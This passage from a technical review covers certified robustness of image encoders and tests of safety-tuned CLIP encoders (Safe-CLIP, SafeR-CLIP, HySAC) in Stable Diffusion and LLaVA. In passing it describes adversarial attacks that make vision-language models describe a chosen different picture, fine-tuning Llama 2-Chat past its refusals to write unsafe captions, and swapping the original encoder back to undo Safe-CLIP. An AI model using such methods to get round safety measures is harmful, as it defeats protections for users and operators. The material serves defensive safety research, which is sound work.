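$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}-\mathcal L\;\le\; L(W)\,C_1\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<r}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2\;+\;C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

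The sum is the average distance an attacker can move the features, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score. L(W) measures the size of the matrix, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The last term covers sampling error and shrinks as n grows.

The proof bounds the effect of an attack at each step. The attack moves the features by some distance, the matrix multiplies that distance by at most its norm, and the loss grows by at most C₁ times the resulting change in the scores. A standard inequality about averages then bounds the sampling error. The proof doesn't depend on how the encoder or the matrix was trained.

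For classification there is a criterion for each input. If the predictor picks class y, the attack cannot change that choice as long as

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

where s_j is the score of class j and W_j is its row in the matrix. Suppose the winning class scores 3, the runner-up scores 1, and their rows differ by a vector of length 4. The features can then move by 0.5 without the runner-up overtaking the winner.

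In experiments, both results were correct but loose. Nern and colleagues took an image encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and fitted a linear predictor for the ten classes of the similar CIFAR-10. Without its sampling term, the bound on the increase in loss under attack was about 8.6, while the attack they ran raised the loss by 0.74. The predictor withstood the attack on 42.2% of the images, including all of the 13.4% that met the criterion.

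One of their encoders had very different sensitivity scores on two kinds of pictures. After adversarial training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it scored 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothes. A linear predictor on top of this encoder classified 87% of the clothes correctly without an attack and 0% with one. This result is consistent with the theorem, because a sensitivity of 53.2 allows a very large loss. An encoder-level claim based on the ImageNet score would have misled anyone who used the encoder for clothes.

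The score also stops being valid if someone trains the encoder further. When the researchers updated the CIFAR-100 encoder along with the predictor, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. A swap avoids this problem because it doesn't change either part's weights.

Nern and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover a nonlinear model on top of the features. In the first version of LLaVA, the projection layer is a single matrix, so the same reasoning limits how far an attack can move the visual tokens, but it does not cover the language model that processes them. In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) handle some nonlinearity, but only for two-layer networks and data generated by a simple formula. They show that adversarial training pushes each hidden unit to respond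 to one or a few underlying features of the data. If every unit responds to just one, a downstream task can inherit the robustness without adversarial training of its own.

### Smoothing the encoder

The sensitivity score in Nern and colleagues' bound contains a maximum over all possible attacks. They estimated it by running an attack, which gives only a lower limit on that maximum. Randomized smoothing changes the model so that an upper limit can be proved.

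The method was originally applied to classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input x, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts x by a distance much smaller than σ, the noisy copies have nearly the same distribution as before, so the proportion of copies that receive each answer can't change much. One can use the size of the majority to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no attack changes the answer. The proof requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so the method can handle large models.

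Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply the idea to an encoder. There are no votes to count, so their smoothed encoder averages the feature vectors:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+\eta)\,]$$

where f scales its features to length 1. They then measure how well the original encoder withstands random noise, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\hat S(x)=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathbb E_\eta[\cos(f(x+\eta),f(x))]\bigr)$$

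Their theorem turns this resistance to random noise into resistance to attack. For every x′ within distance r of x,

$$\cos\bigl(\hat f(x'),f(x)\bigr)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))-\frac r\sigma\Bigr)-1$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) is greater than r/σ. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The right-hand side is the *Feature Cosine Similarity Bound*.

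Suppose σ is 0.5 and noisy copies of a picture have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, so Ŝ is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is 1.645. For an attack of size 0.25, r/σ is 0.5. Subtracting that from 1.645 gives 1.145, and Φ(1.145) is 0.874, so the bound is 2 × 0.874 − 1, or about 0.75. Doubling the attack size to 0.5 lowers the bound to about 0.48.

The proof uses the fact that when any quantity between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input. The worst case is a quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary, and a direct calculation shows that even this case stays within the limit. Xia and colleagues apply this fact to the similarity between f(x) and the features of noisy inputs. An attack of size r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹ of the average similarity by at most r/σ, and converting back to a cosine gives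 the formula.

Ordinary encoders do poorly under this much noise. Xia and colleagues therefore add a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that adjusts the features after it, without retraining the encoder. At σ = 0.5, CLIP's certified similarity stayed above 0.5 within an average radius of 0.101 without these additions and 0.455 with them. A change of length 0.455, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, alters each colour value by less than a third of one brightness step out of 255.

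#### From features to predictions

To get from similar features to an unchanged prediction, the downstream step has to be simple enough to analyse. Xia and colleagues work out the case in which a system picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Let a_y be the picture's similarity to the winning caption, a_k its similarity to a rival, and ρ the similarity between the two captions. The winner stays ahead of the rival if the attacked features have a cosine similarity with the clean ones above

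$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

γ is about 0.82 when the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the captions are unrelated (ρ = 0). It is 0.997 when the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25 and the captions resemble each other (ρ = 0.8), so hardly any attack is small enough for the guarantee to cover.

The experiments showed the same pattern. On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP was paired with a classifier that compares features with one learned vector per class. It classified 95.9% of the pictures correctly, and 72.6% were certified, meaning that no attack of length 0.5 could change the correct answer. Standard randomized smoothing, which was designed for classifiers, certified 73.3%. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs whose captions are often alike, CLIP found a correct caption for 56.1% of the pictures. At the noise level with the largest average radius, 19.6%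 were certified against attacks of length 0.125 and 9.3% against attacks of length 0.5.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers any task whose prediction is a vector of length 1. It limits how far the prediction's similarity to a target vector can fall, again in terms of the certified cosine. The theorem does not cover captions written word by word, because they are not vectors of this kind.

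#### Smoothed encoders in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

For vision-language models, Xia and colleagues report test results rather than certificates. They put smoothed encoders into two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, and used attacks that could shift each colour value by up to 16/255. The attacks were meant to make the model describe a different picture, chosen in advance. The table gives results under FOA, which the researchers treat as the strongest of their three attacks.

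| Task and model | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Attack success without | Attack success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, LLaVA-1.5 | 1% | 65% | 94% | 6% |
| Captions, OpenFlamingo | 1% | 57% | 87% | 1% |
| Classification, LLaVA-1.5 | 3.8% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 0.2% |
| Answering questions, LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 43% | 22% | 0% |

On unattacked images, smoothing left LLaVA's caption accuracy at 92% and lowered OpenFlamingo's by 3 points. When the attacker could shift colour values by 32/255, LLaVA's classification accuracy with smoothing fell to 35.2%.

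These are large improvements, but the theorem doesn't account for them. An attack that shifts every colour value of a LLaVA-sized picture by 16/255 has a length of about 36, far beyond CLIP's average certified radius of 0.267 at the noise level in these tests. The tests also averaged only 8 noisy copies per picture, while the certificates used 10,000. By Xia and colleagues' reported running times, 10,000 copies would take LLaVA around nine minutes per picture. The attackers had full access to the encoder and the added networks but used their original attack settings, so an attack designed to average over the random noise might do better.

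In one comparison, the encoder whose features changed less under attack led to less accurate captions. TeCoA is an image encoder trained to resist attacks. Under FOA, its features had a similarity of 0.674 to its clean features, compared with 0.587 for the smoothed original encoder. LLaVA captioned 21% of the pictures correctly with TeCoA and 65% with the smoothed encoder. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had moved TeCoA's features away from those the language model was trained with. The similarity scores don't measure that shift, because each compares an encoder's features under attack with the same encoder's clean features.

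Xia and colleagues note that their certificates for predictions rely on decision rules based on cosine similarity, which may not cover open-ended text from a vision-language model, and they leave autoregressive generation to future work. In autoregressive generation, each token depends on the ones before it. If an attack changes the third word of a caption, every later word depends on the altered text, so a certificate would have to cover the choice of every token. They also mention earlier research that smooths a whole generative model and reduces its output to a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". This gives a guarantee about the output, but requires running the complete model on each noisy copy of the input.

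Smoothing has a more basic limit for unsafe content. It keeps the features of a tampered picture near those of the original, so if the original is explicit, the guarantee preserves an accurate description of it.

### How far a generator can stretch a small change

A generator that is neither linear nor a comparison of cosines needs another kind of link between features and output. The usual candidate is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

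$$\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|\quad\text{for all features }u\text{ and }v$$

with every other input to the generator, including the starting noise, held fixed. If features move by at most 0.1 and a generator stretches distances at most fivefold, the output moves by at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In a 512 by 512 picture with colour values between 0 and 1, a total change of 0.5 would be practically invisible.

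A constant like this would also be useful for redirection. If an encoder provably placed every unsafe prompt's features within 0.1 of some harmless prompt's features, the resulting picture would be within 0.5 of the one the harmless prompt gives for the same noise. Developers would then only need to check the pictures from harmless prompts.

Real certificates and generators are both far from these numbers. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995. Feature-space smoothing typically certifies similarities nearer 0.5, which allows a distance of 1. In the generator, guidance alone multiplies the effect of a change in the features. With a guidance scale of 7.5, a denoiser that amplifies a change fivefold produces a noise estimate that moves by up to 37.5 times the original change in one of many steps.

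It is doubtful that standard designs have a Lipschitz constant L. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention, in which a sequence attends to itself, has none. The cross-attention layers that bring a prompt into Stable Diffusion can behave the same way. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and values D and 0, so the layer returns D/2. If a small change to the features raises the first token's score by 0.1, its weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.525 and the output moves by about 0.025 × D, which is 0.1 when D is 4 and 10 when D is 400. Nothing in the formula limits D, so no single L works for all features.

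Real features stay within some range, and within a range a Lipschitz constant exists. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, collects several such local bounds, which grow with sequence length and feature size. The simplest way to bound a stack of layers is to multiply their constants, but the result grows quickly. Ten layers that each stretch distances up to fivefold get a combined bound of almost ten million. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient for large networks.

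Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced the bound during training by limiting the size of the weight matrices. Their language models had 145 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A model with a proven bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a normal model. To match the normal model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which would allow a change of 0.1 in the input to move the output by 10²⁶³. A bound that large is useless as a guarantee. The model is almost certainly much less sensitive than its bound allows, though nobody has proved a tighter one. The largest internal value they saw in it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the normal model.

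No useful Lipschitz constant from text features to finished picture, or from image features to caption, appears to be known for any diffusion or captioning model in actual use. There are partial results for diffusion models. *Conditioning Matters* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates a Lipschitz constant for text-guided models and finds that it falls as prompts become more detailed. However, that constant describes sensitivity to the half-finished picture with the text held fixed, and an estimate can miss the worst case. *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* (2023) proves that a denoiser's output can change infinitely fast near the end of generation, but as the time step varies, not the text. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives a constant for a diffusion model used to classify pictures rather than generate them.

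Randomized smoothing of the generator itself has not provided the missing guarantee either. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which tries to certify that a hidden ownership mark survives changes to a model's weights, explains that such certificates were built for small classifiers and do not transfer directly to text-to-image diffusion models.

*ProTIP* (2024) makes only a statistical claim about the whole system. It changes a prompt at random many times, checks whether each change leaves the distribution of pictures the same, and computes a lower bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the share of changes that do. This works on real text-to-image models because it needs no constant for any component. However, the bound covers only random changes, not wording that a user chooses deliberately to get an unsafe picture.

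## Safe-CLIP inside Stable Diffusion and LLaVA

No useful theorem links an encoder's features to the output of a large generator, so researchers have to test the effect by experiment. They train a safer encoder, score it by itself, then swap it into a generator and count the unsafe outputs. This line of work began with Safe-CLIP, which Poppi and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in 2024. Its successor, *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025), changed the training and greatly improved the encoder's own scores, but made the generated pictures hardly any safer.

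### How Safe-CLIP learns to ignore unsafe content

Let t* be an unsafe sentence and c(t*) the same sentence with the unsafe content removed. If T₀ is CLIP's original text encoder and T the new one, the goal is

$$T(t^*)\approx T(c(t^*))\approx T_0(c(t^*))$$

where ≈ means a high cosine similarity. The first half makes the new encoder ignore the unsafe content. The second half puts the result where the old encoder would have put the cleaned sentence, so that a generator trained with the old encoder can still use it. The image encoder V has the same goal for pictures.

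No function can remove the unsafe content from any given sentence, so Poppi and colleagues trained on examples. Their dataset, ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), has 165,000 sets, each containing a harmless photograph and its caption from COCO, an unsafe rewrite of the caption, and a picture generated from the rewrite. To write the unsafe captions, they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a language model that normally refuses such requests, on only 100 example pairs. A second round of training favoured rewrites that GPT-3.5 classed as unsafe and whose CLIP features stayed close to those of the original caption. The rewrites cover twenty categories, including hate, violence, nudity and theft.

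Twenty people checked 1,000 of these sets. They judged 89.6% of the supposedly unsafe captions to be unsafe, but only 73.2% of the supposedly unsafe pictures. Training on the remaining quarter or so of those pictures therefore taught the encoder to redirect harmless content.

Training combines two redirection losses with two preservation losses. The simpler redirection loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\cos(T(t_i^*),T_0(t_i))+\cos(V(v_i^*),V_0(v_i))\bigr]$$

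where tᵢ and vᵢ are the harmless caption and photograph, and tᵢ* and vᵢ* their unsafe counterparts. It falls as each unsafe item moves towards the features that the old encoder gave its harmless counterpart. The other redirection loss repeats CLIP's original matching task across text and images. The text encoder has to match each unsafe caption with the harmless photograph from its own set, among all the photographs in the batch, and the image encoder has to match each unsafe picture with its harmless caption.

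The preservation losses take the same two forms but use harmless items on both sides, which keeps ordinary inputs near their old positions. All four losses act on pooled embeddings, which neither Stable Diffusion 1 nor LLaVA uses. A later section discusses this mismatch.

### Encoder scores beside system scores

To test the text encoder alone, Poppi and colleagues measured how often unsafe ViSU captions retrieved an unsafe picture from a database. The database held 10,000 random web pictures and 1,000 real pornographic or nude pictures from the training data of NudeNet, a nudity classifier. To test the image encoder, they used unsafe pictures to retrieve captions. A third set of pictures came from SMID, a research collection that includes scenes of harm and discrimination.

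The Safe-CLIP paper tested its text encoder by swapping it into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generating five images per prompt. The prompts came from ViSU's test set and from I2P, a collection of prompts written by real users. The classifier NudeNet checked the images for nudity, and Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, checked them for a wider range of offensive content. To test the image encoder, the paper swapped it into a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, prompted the model to describe unsafe images, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the captions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results in each test.

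| Test | Level | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe captions retrieving pictures, NudeNet set | Encoder | 57.1% | 8.4% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, ViSU prompts | System | 26.2% | 3.6% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, I2P prompts | System | 35.7% | 22.2% | 38% |
| NudeNet pictures retrieving captions | Encoder | 65.6% | 28.8% | 56% |
| LLaVA's captions for NudeNet pictures | System | 62.6% | 26.7% | 57% |
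| SMID pictures retrieving captions | Encoder | 41.4% | 34.5% | 17% |
| LLaVA's captions for SMID pictures | System | 22.2% | 11.7% | 47% |

Every rate of unsafe content fell when Safe-CLIP replaced the original encoder, so the swap works to some extent in both Stable Diffusion and LLaVA. In two cases, the relative drops in retrieval and generation were similar, but they differed for I2P prompts and SMID pictures. On SMID, LLaVA's captions improved far more than expected from the retrieval score.

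The close match on NudeNet pictures also disappears with a different version of LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 uses a higher-resolution CLIP encoder, which Poppi and colleagues tuned in the same way. That encoder's retrieval score improved slightly less than before, from 63.4% to 32.3%, yet unsafe captions from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 65.8% to 12.3%. The language model also makes a difference, since with this same encoder, SMID pictures led to unsafe captions 4.8% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.7% in LLaVA-1.6.

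### Why I2P prompts are harder

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from a website where people share prompts for image generators. The prompts cover seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Safe-CLIP reduced the number of unsafe pictures by 86% for ViSU prompts, but by only 38% for I2P prompts.

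One probable reason is that the ViSU test resembles the training data. The same language model generated the unsafe captions in both, for the same twenty categories and in the style of COCO captions. I2P prompts differ in style and often contain words such as "realistic", "detailed" and "portrait", so the ViSU result may not carry over to them.

Many I2P prompts also contain little unsafe content for the encoder to remove. GPT-3.5 classed 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe captions as NSFW but only 13.9% of the I2P prompts. Yet Stable Diffusion with its original encoder made unsafe pictures more often from I2P prompts (35.7%) than from ViSU prompts (26.2%). Much of the unsafe content in pictures made from I2P prompts must therefore come from the generator's associations with apparently harmless words.

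Schramowski and colleagues measured one such association by giving Stable Diffusion the name of a country followed by the word "body" and generating 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. A prompt like this has no unsafe part to delete, so an encoder that met Safe-CLIP's condition perfectly would leave it unchanged. The generator premise fails in this case. Swapping the encoder doesn't help, but training a new generator with Safe-CLIP from the start, as in *No Safe Dose* (2026), might.

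### Better redirection without safer pictures

Yousaf and colleagues argue that Safe-CLIP's training pairs are too rigid. For example, Safe-CLIP's training dataset, ViSU, pairs an unsafe caption about a gun on a table next to a child with a harmless one about a cake and fruit. A caption about a child sitting at a table with food would be a much better target. But if that caption is in the same batch, the matching loss treats it as a wrong match and pushes the unsafe caption's features away from it.

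SafeR-CLIP instead redirects each unsafe caption to the harmless caption in the dataset that the original CLIP considers most similar. It also replaces the matching loss with a comparison of two similarities:

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{\,a-b}\bigr)$$

If an unsafe picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own unsafe caption and 0.2 to the chosen harmless caption, the loss is 0.74. If training changes these similarities to 0.1 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.55. The loss uses no other harmless captions, so it doesn't push the picture away from any of them. Training starts with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder ones later.

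The researchers built NSFWCaps to measure redirection on better-matched pairs. It contains 1,000 harmless image-caption pairs with unsafe counterparts. A language model changed only the safety-relevant details of each caption, for example by adding a handgun beside a vase of flowers. On a scale where identical captions score 1, the safe and unsafe captions have an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU.

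An unsafe caption counts as correctly redirected if it retrieves the harmless picture paired with it from a collection of safe and unsafe ones. This happened for 3.8% of the captions with the original CLIP, 35.4% with a retrained Safe-CLIP, and 79.5% with SafeR-CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues then put both safety-tuned encoders into Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Measure | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP, retrained | SafeR-CLIP |
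|---|---|---|---|
| Correct redirection on NSFWCaps (higher is better) | 3.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| Unsafe pictures from I2P prompts | 37.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Unsafe pictures from ViSU prompts | 23.9% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

SafeR-CLIP redirects correctly more than twice as often as Safe-CLIP, but its rates of unsafe pictures are only 0.1 points lower. This may be partly because the redirection score measures relevance as well as safety. Suppose one encoder retrieves the right picture for 35 of 100 unsafe captions, some other harmless picture for 60, and an unsafe picture for 5, while a second encoder gets 80, 15 and 5. The second encoder's redirection score would be more than twice as high, although both retrieve unsafe pictures equally often.

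That can't be the whole explanation, because SafeR-CLIP also did better on a test that counts unsafe results directly. In searches of a database containing real NudeNet pictures using unsafe captions, the share of unsafe results fell from 43.1% with Safe-CLIP to 27.0% with SafeR-CLIP. The original CLIP scored 99.6% on this version of the test and 57.1% on Poppi and colleagues' version, so the scores are comparable only within each paper. SafeR-CLIP's improvement on this test also had no visible effect on the generated pictures.

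Safe-CLIP helped somewhat in LLaVA. The share of unsafe captions fell from 31.5% to 25.4% for NudeNet pictures, but only from 27.9% to 27.6% for a second collection of explicit pictures.

Yousaf and colleagues also tuned a CLIP model on ViSU's harmless pairs alone, without redirection. It scored only 4.6% on NSFWCaps, and 34.4% of the pictures generated with it on I2P were still unsafe. An encoder score therefore seems useful for detecting whether redirection has happened at all, but it was a poor guide to which of two redirecting encoders would produce safer pictures.

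### Two I2P rates for Safe-CLIP

Poppi and colleagues report that 22.2% of the pictures Stable Diffusion generates with Safe-CLIP on I2P are unsafe, while Yousaf and colleagues report 16.1%. Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with their own settings, including a lower learning rate and smaller batches, so their encoder weights differed. They also measured safety differently, applying only NudeNet to pictures from sexual prompts and only Q16 to the rest, whereas Poppi and colleagues combined both classifiers for every picture.

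They also made three pictures per prompt instead of five, which affects the sampling error but shouldn't shift the rate. They reported the unweighted mean of the seven category rates, while the original figure covers all prompts together. Averaging this way doesn't explain the lower number, because the unweighted mean of the original category rates is 24.0%.

A later test in *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the other causes. It used Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with both classifiers and five images per prompt. The next table gives the published rates for sexual prompts and the unweighted mean of the rates for the other six categories.

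| Encoder and test | Classifiers | Sexual prompts | Other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP, original test | Both | 15.9% | 25.4% |
| Safe-CLIP, 2026 test | Both | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| Safe-CLIP, retrained, 2025 test | One per category | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| SafeR-CLIP, 2025 test | One per category | 1.4% | 18.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP, 2026 test | Both | 10.4% | 18.5% |

For sexual prompts, the choice of classifiers probably explains most of the gap. SafeR-CLIP's rate was 1.4% with NudeNet alone and 10.4% with both classifiers. In the other categories, SafeR-CLIP's rate was almost the same either way, so the choice of classifiers can't easily explain why Safe-CLIP's rate was 18.6% in one paper and 23% to 25% in the others. The likely cause is that retraining Safe-CLIP produced a different and somewhat safer encoder. Given ViSU's unsafe captions, the retrained version also found the matching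 harmless picture more often, 14.5% of the time compared with 8.0% for the original.

The name "Safe-CLIP" thus covers at least two encoders, and the comparison with SafeR-CLIP depends on which one is used. In the 2026 test, SafeR-CLIP had the lower overall rate on I2P (16.8% against 21.8%), but Safe-CLIP had the lower rate on ViSU prompts (4.1% against 6.9%). The finding that better redirection made no difference to the pictures comes from the comparison in which Yousaf and colleagues trained both encoders under the same conditions. That comparison is a fairer test of the training method, but it covers only one pair of encoders.

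ShieldCLIP, the new encoder in the 2026 paper, reached 3.5% on I2P and 1.2% on ViSU prompts. Its developers labelled each generated caption and picture separately, because an unsafe caption can produce a safe picture and a safe caption can produce an unsafe one. In 39% of the generated pairs in their new dataset, only the caption or only the picture was unsafe. ShieldCLIP redirects only the unsafe member of such a pair, whereas Safe-CLIP's training treated both as unsafe.

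This result means that an encoder swap can perform better on I2P than it did in the earlier tests. Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 often flags harmless pictures, with a false-alarm rate roughly equal to the lowest rates they measured on I2P, about 9% to 10%. Some of the 16% to 22% in the earlier tests may therefore be false alarms. But the false-alarm rate evidently varies with the pictures, since ShieldCLIP's total, which includes false alarms, is only 3.5%.

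### The cost on ordinary inputs

A replacement encoder is also supposed to handle harmless inputs as well as the original. Yousaf and colleagues tested this with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP matches each picture to one of several class names without having been trained on those classes. Average accuracy over 11 collections was 74.3% for the original CLIP, 52.2% for the retrained Safe-CLIP and 60.2% for SafeR-CLIP. The model tuned only on harmless pairs scored 67.3%. Fine-tuning on ViSU's harmless data therefore accounts for about 7 of the 22.1 points Safe-CLIP lost, and redirection for the other 15.

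How much accuracy Safe-CLIP loses depends on the image collection, and perhaps on the version of the encoder tested. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, found that accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and by less than 2 points on two other collections of everyday objects. The 11 collections in the other test include harder tasks, such as telling apart 102 kinds of flowers or 196 models of cars.

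The generators lost less than the 22-point drop in zero-shot accuracy might suggest. Poppi and colleagues generated 30,000 pictures from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion and compared them with real photographs using FID, which measures the distance between two sets of pictures, so lower is better. With Safe-CLIP, the FID rose from 14.7 to 15.7. The training captions also came from COCO, but web captions gave a similar result, with the FID rising from 20.1 to 21.9. The swap hurt LLaVA-1.5 more. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on POPE, a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture, fell from 87.0% to 82.8%. So zero-shot accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the system, because it shows that harmless features have moved but not how much the move matters to a particular generator.

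### Safe-CLIP combined with safety guidance

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method for which Schramowski and colleagues created I2P, works inside the generator and leaves the encoder unchanged. At every step the denoiser makes a third noise estimate, ε_S, from a text that lists twenty unsafe concepts. SLD then combines the estimates as

$$\varepsilon_0+w\,(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_0-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,(\varepsilon_S-\varepsilon_0)$$

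where ε₀, ε_c and w are the estimate without the prompt, the estimate with it, and the guidance scale, as before. Subtracting γ steers the picture away from the listed concepts. The weight μ is set separately for each entry of the estimate, and is zero where ε_c already exceeds ε_S by more than a chosen threshold. SLD comes in several strengths, and SLD-Strong is the strongest that Poppi and colleagues tested.

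Adding Safe-CLIP to another safety measure, SLD-Strong, in Stable Diffusion v1.4 lowered the unsafe rate on ViSU prompts from 5.6% to 1.8%. On I2P, the overall rate fell from 13.5% to 13.0%, but the rate rose in five of the seven categories.

| I2P category | SLD-Strong | SLD-Strong with Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| Harassment | 13.6% | 14.0% |
| Violence | 18.8% | 17.6% |
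| Self-harm | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Sexual content | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Shocking images | 21.5% | 20.2% |
| Illegal activity | 11.2% | 13.1% |

In Stable Diffusion 2.0, which needs a different CLIP encoder, SLD-Strong did worse with Safe-CLIP added than alone, with the I2P rate rising from 12.4% to 16.6%. Poppi and colleagues suggest that such strong guidance doesn't combine well with their fine-tuned embedding space.

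A more specific explanation is that SLD depends on the encoder to represent unsafe concepts accurately, because its list of concepts passes through the same text encoder as the prompt. If Safe-CLIP redirects "violence, nudity, blood" to something harmless, ε_S no longer represents unsafe content, and subtracting it has little effect. The figures for Stable Diffusion 2.0 fit this explanation. SLD-Strong cut the unsafe rate from 36.9% to 12.4% with the original encoder, but only from 17.2% to 16.6% with Safe-CLIP.

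Other results fit less well. Negative prompts, a simpler way to steer the generator away from listed words, also use the text encoder, yet they lowered Safe-CLIP's rate in Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 17.2% to 13.7%. Yousaf and colleagues also found that adding SLD-Strong in Stable Diffusion v1.4 lowered SafeR-CLIP's I2P rate from 16.0% to 12.0%. The interference therefore depends on the encoder, generator and form of guidance, but it can still make the whole system less safe even when the encoder is safer by itself.

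Poppi and colleagues say Safe-CLIP has one advantage over SLD and output filters: a user can't disable it just by editing the program. This holds when a company runs the generator on its own servers, but someone with a local copy of Stable Diffusion can download the original CLIP encoder and swap it back in. The researchers also state that Safe-CLIP "does not provide any guarantee of success", and they show pictures on which it failed.

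### Hyperbolic encoders and the limits of a swap

The encoder with the strongest retrieval results may not be one that a developer can swap into a generator. HySAC, the encoder in the 2025 hyperbolic paper, keeps unsafe content recognisable and places it in a separate region. It maps CLIP's embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved space where the room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out.

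HySAC treats an unsafe item as a more specific version of a harmless one. Its training places harmless texts nearest the centre of the embedding space, followed by harmless pictures, unsafe texts and then unsafe pictures. The software makes a search safe by moving the query straight towards the centre until it reaches a boundary computed from the average distance of harmless items. The safety information is therefore in the distance from the centre, which cosine similarity ignores.

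On ViSU, HySAC, which uses hyperbolic space, retrieved the matching safe image for 30.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues nevertheless set aside hyperbolic encoders as "currently incompatible with downstream applications". They give no further reason and report no test of this.

The hyperbolic paper supports this remark for image generators. Poppi and colleagues tested HySAC on retrieval and classification but not in a generator. They write that using it with Stable Diffusion would require adapting the denoiser to the hyperbolic embeddings. Moving a feature towards the centre changes its length, and cross-attention is sensitive to length. HySAC's training also has no equivalent of Safe-CLIP's preservation losses, which keep harmless features at their old positions.

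Taken literally, the remark is too broad, because search and content filtering are also downstream applications. As a filter, HySAC recognised 99.5% of the NudeNet pictures in one test as unsafe, but on a mixed collection it also flagged 16.5% of the harmless ones.

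## An image generator trained with Safe-CLIP from the start

In the Safe-CLIP tests described so far, the generator was trained with the original CLIP. If it still makes an unsafe picture after Safe-CLIP replaces the original, either the encoder let the request through or the generator added the unsafe content by itself, and we can't tell which from the picture. *No Safe Dose* helps separate these two causes by training image generators from scratch and varying the text encoder and the share of unsafe training images independently.

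### The training runs

The main runs use PRX, an openly available design with a frozen text encoder and a 1.2-billion-parameter generator. Its default encoder is T5-Gemma, a language model component with two billion parameters. The researchers collected 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators such as FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The researchers removed the flagged images to make a dataset with 0% unsafe images, and duplicated them to make datasets with 5% and 9.6%. Each model trained for 100,000 steps with the same settings.

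Each trained model then generated images for 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmless, and the rest were meant to elicit unsafe images, with 1,000 in each of nine categories such as violence, nudity and self-harm. LlavaGuard, LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion's safety checker each checked the images for unsafe content. The rates below are from LlavaGuard unless otherwise noted.

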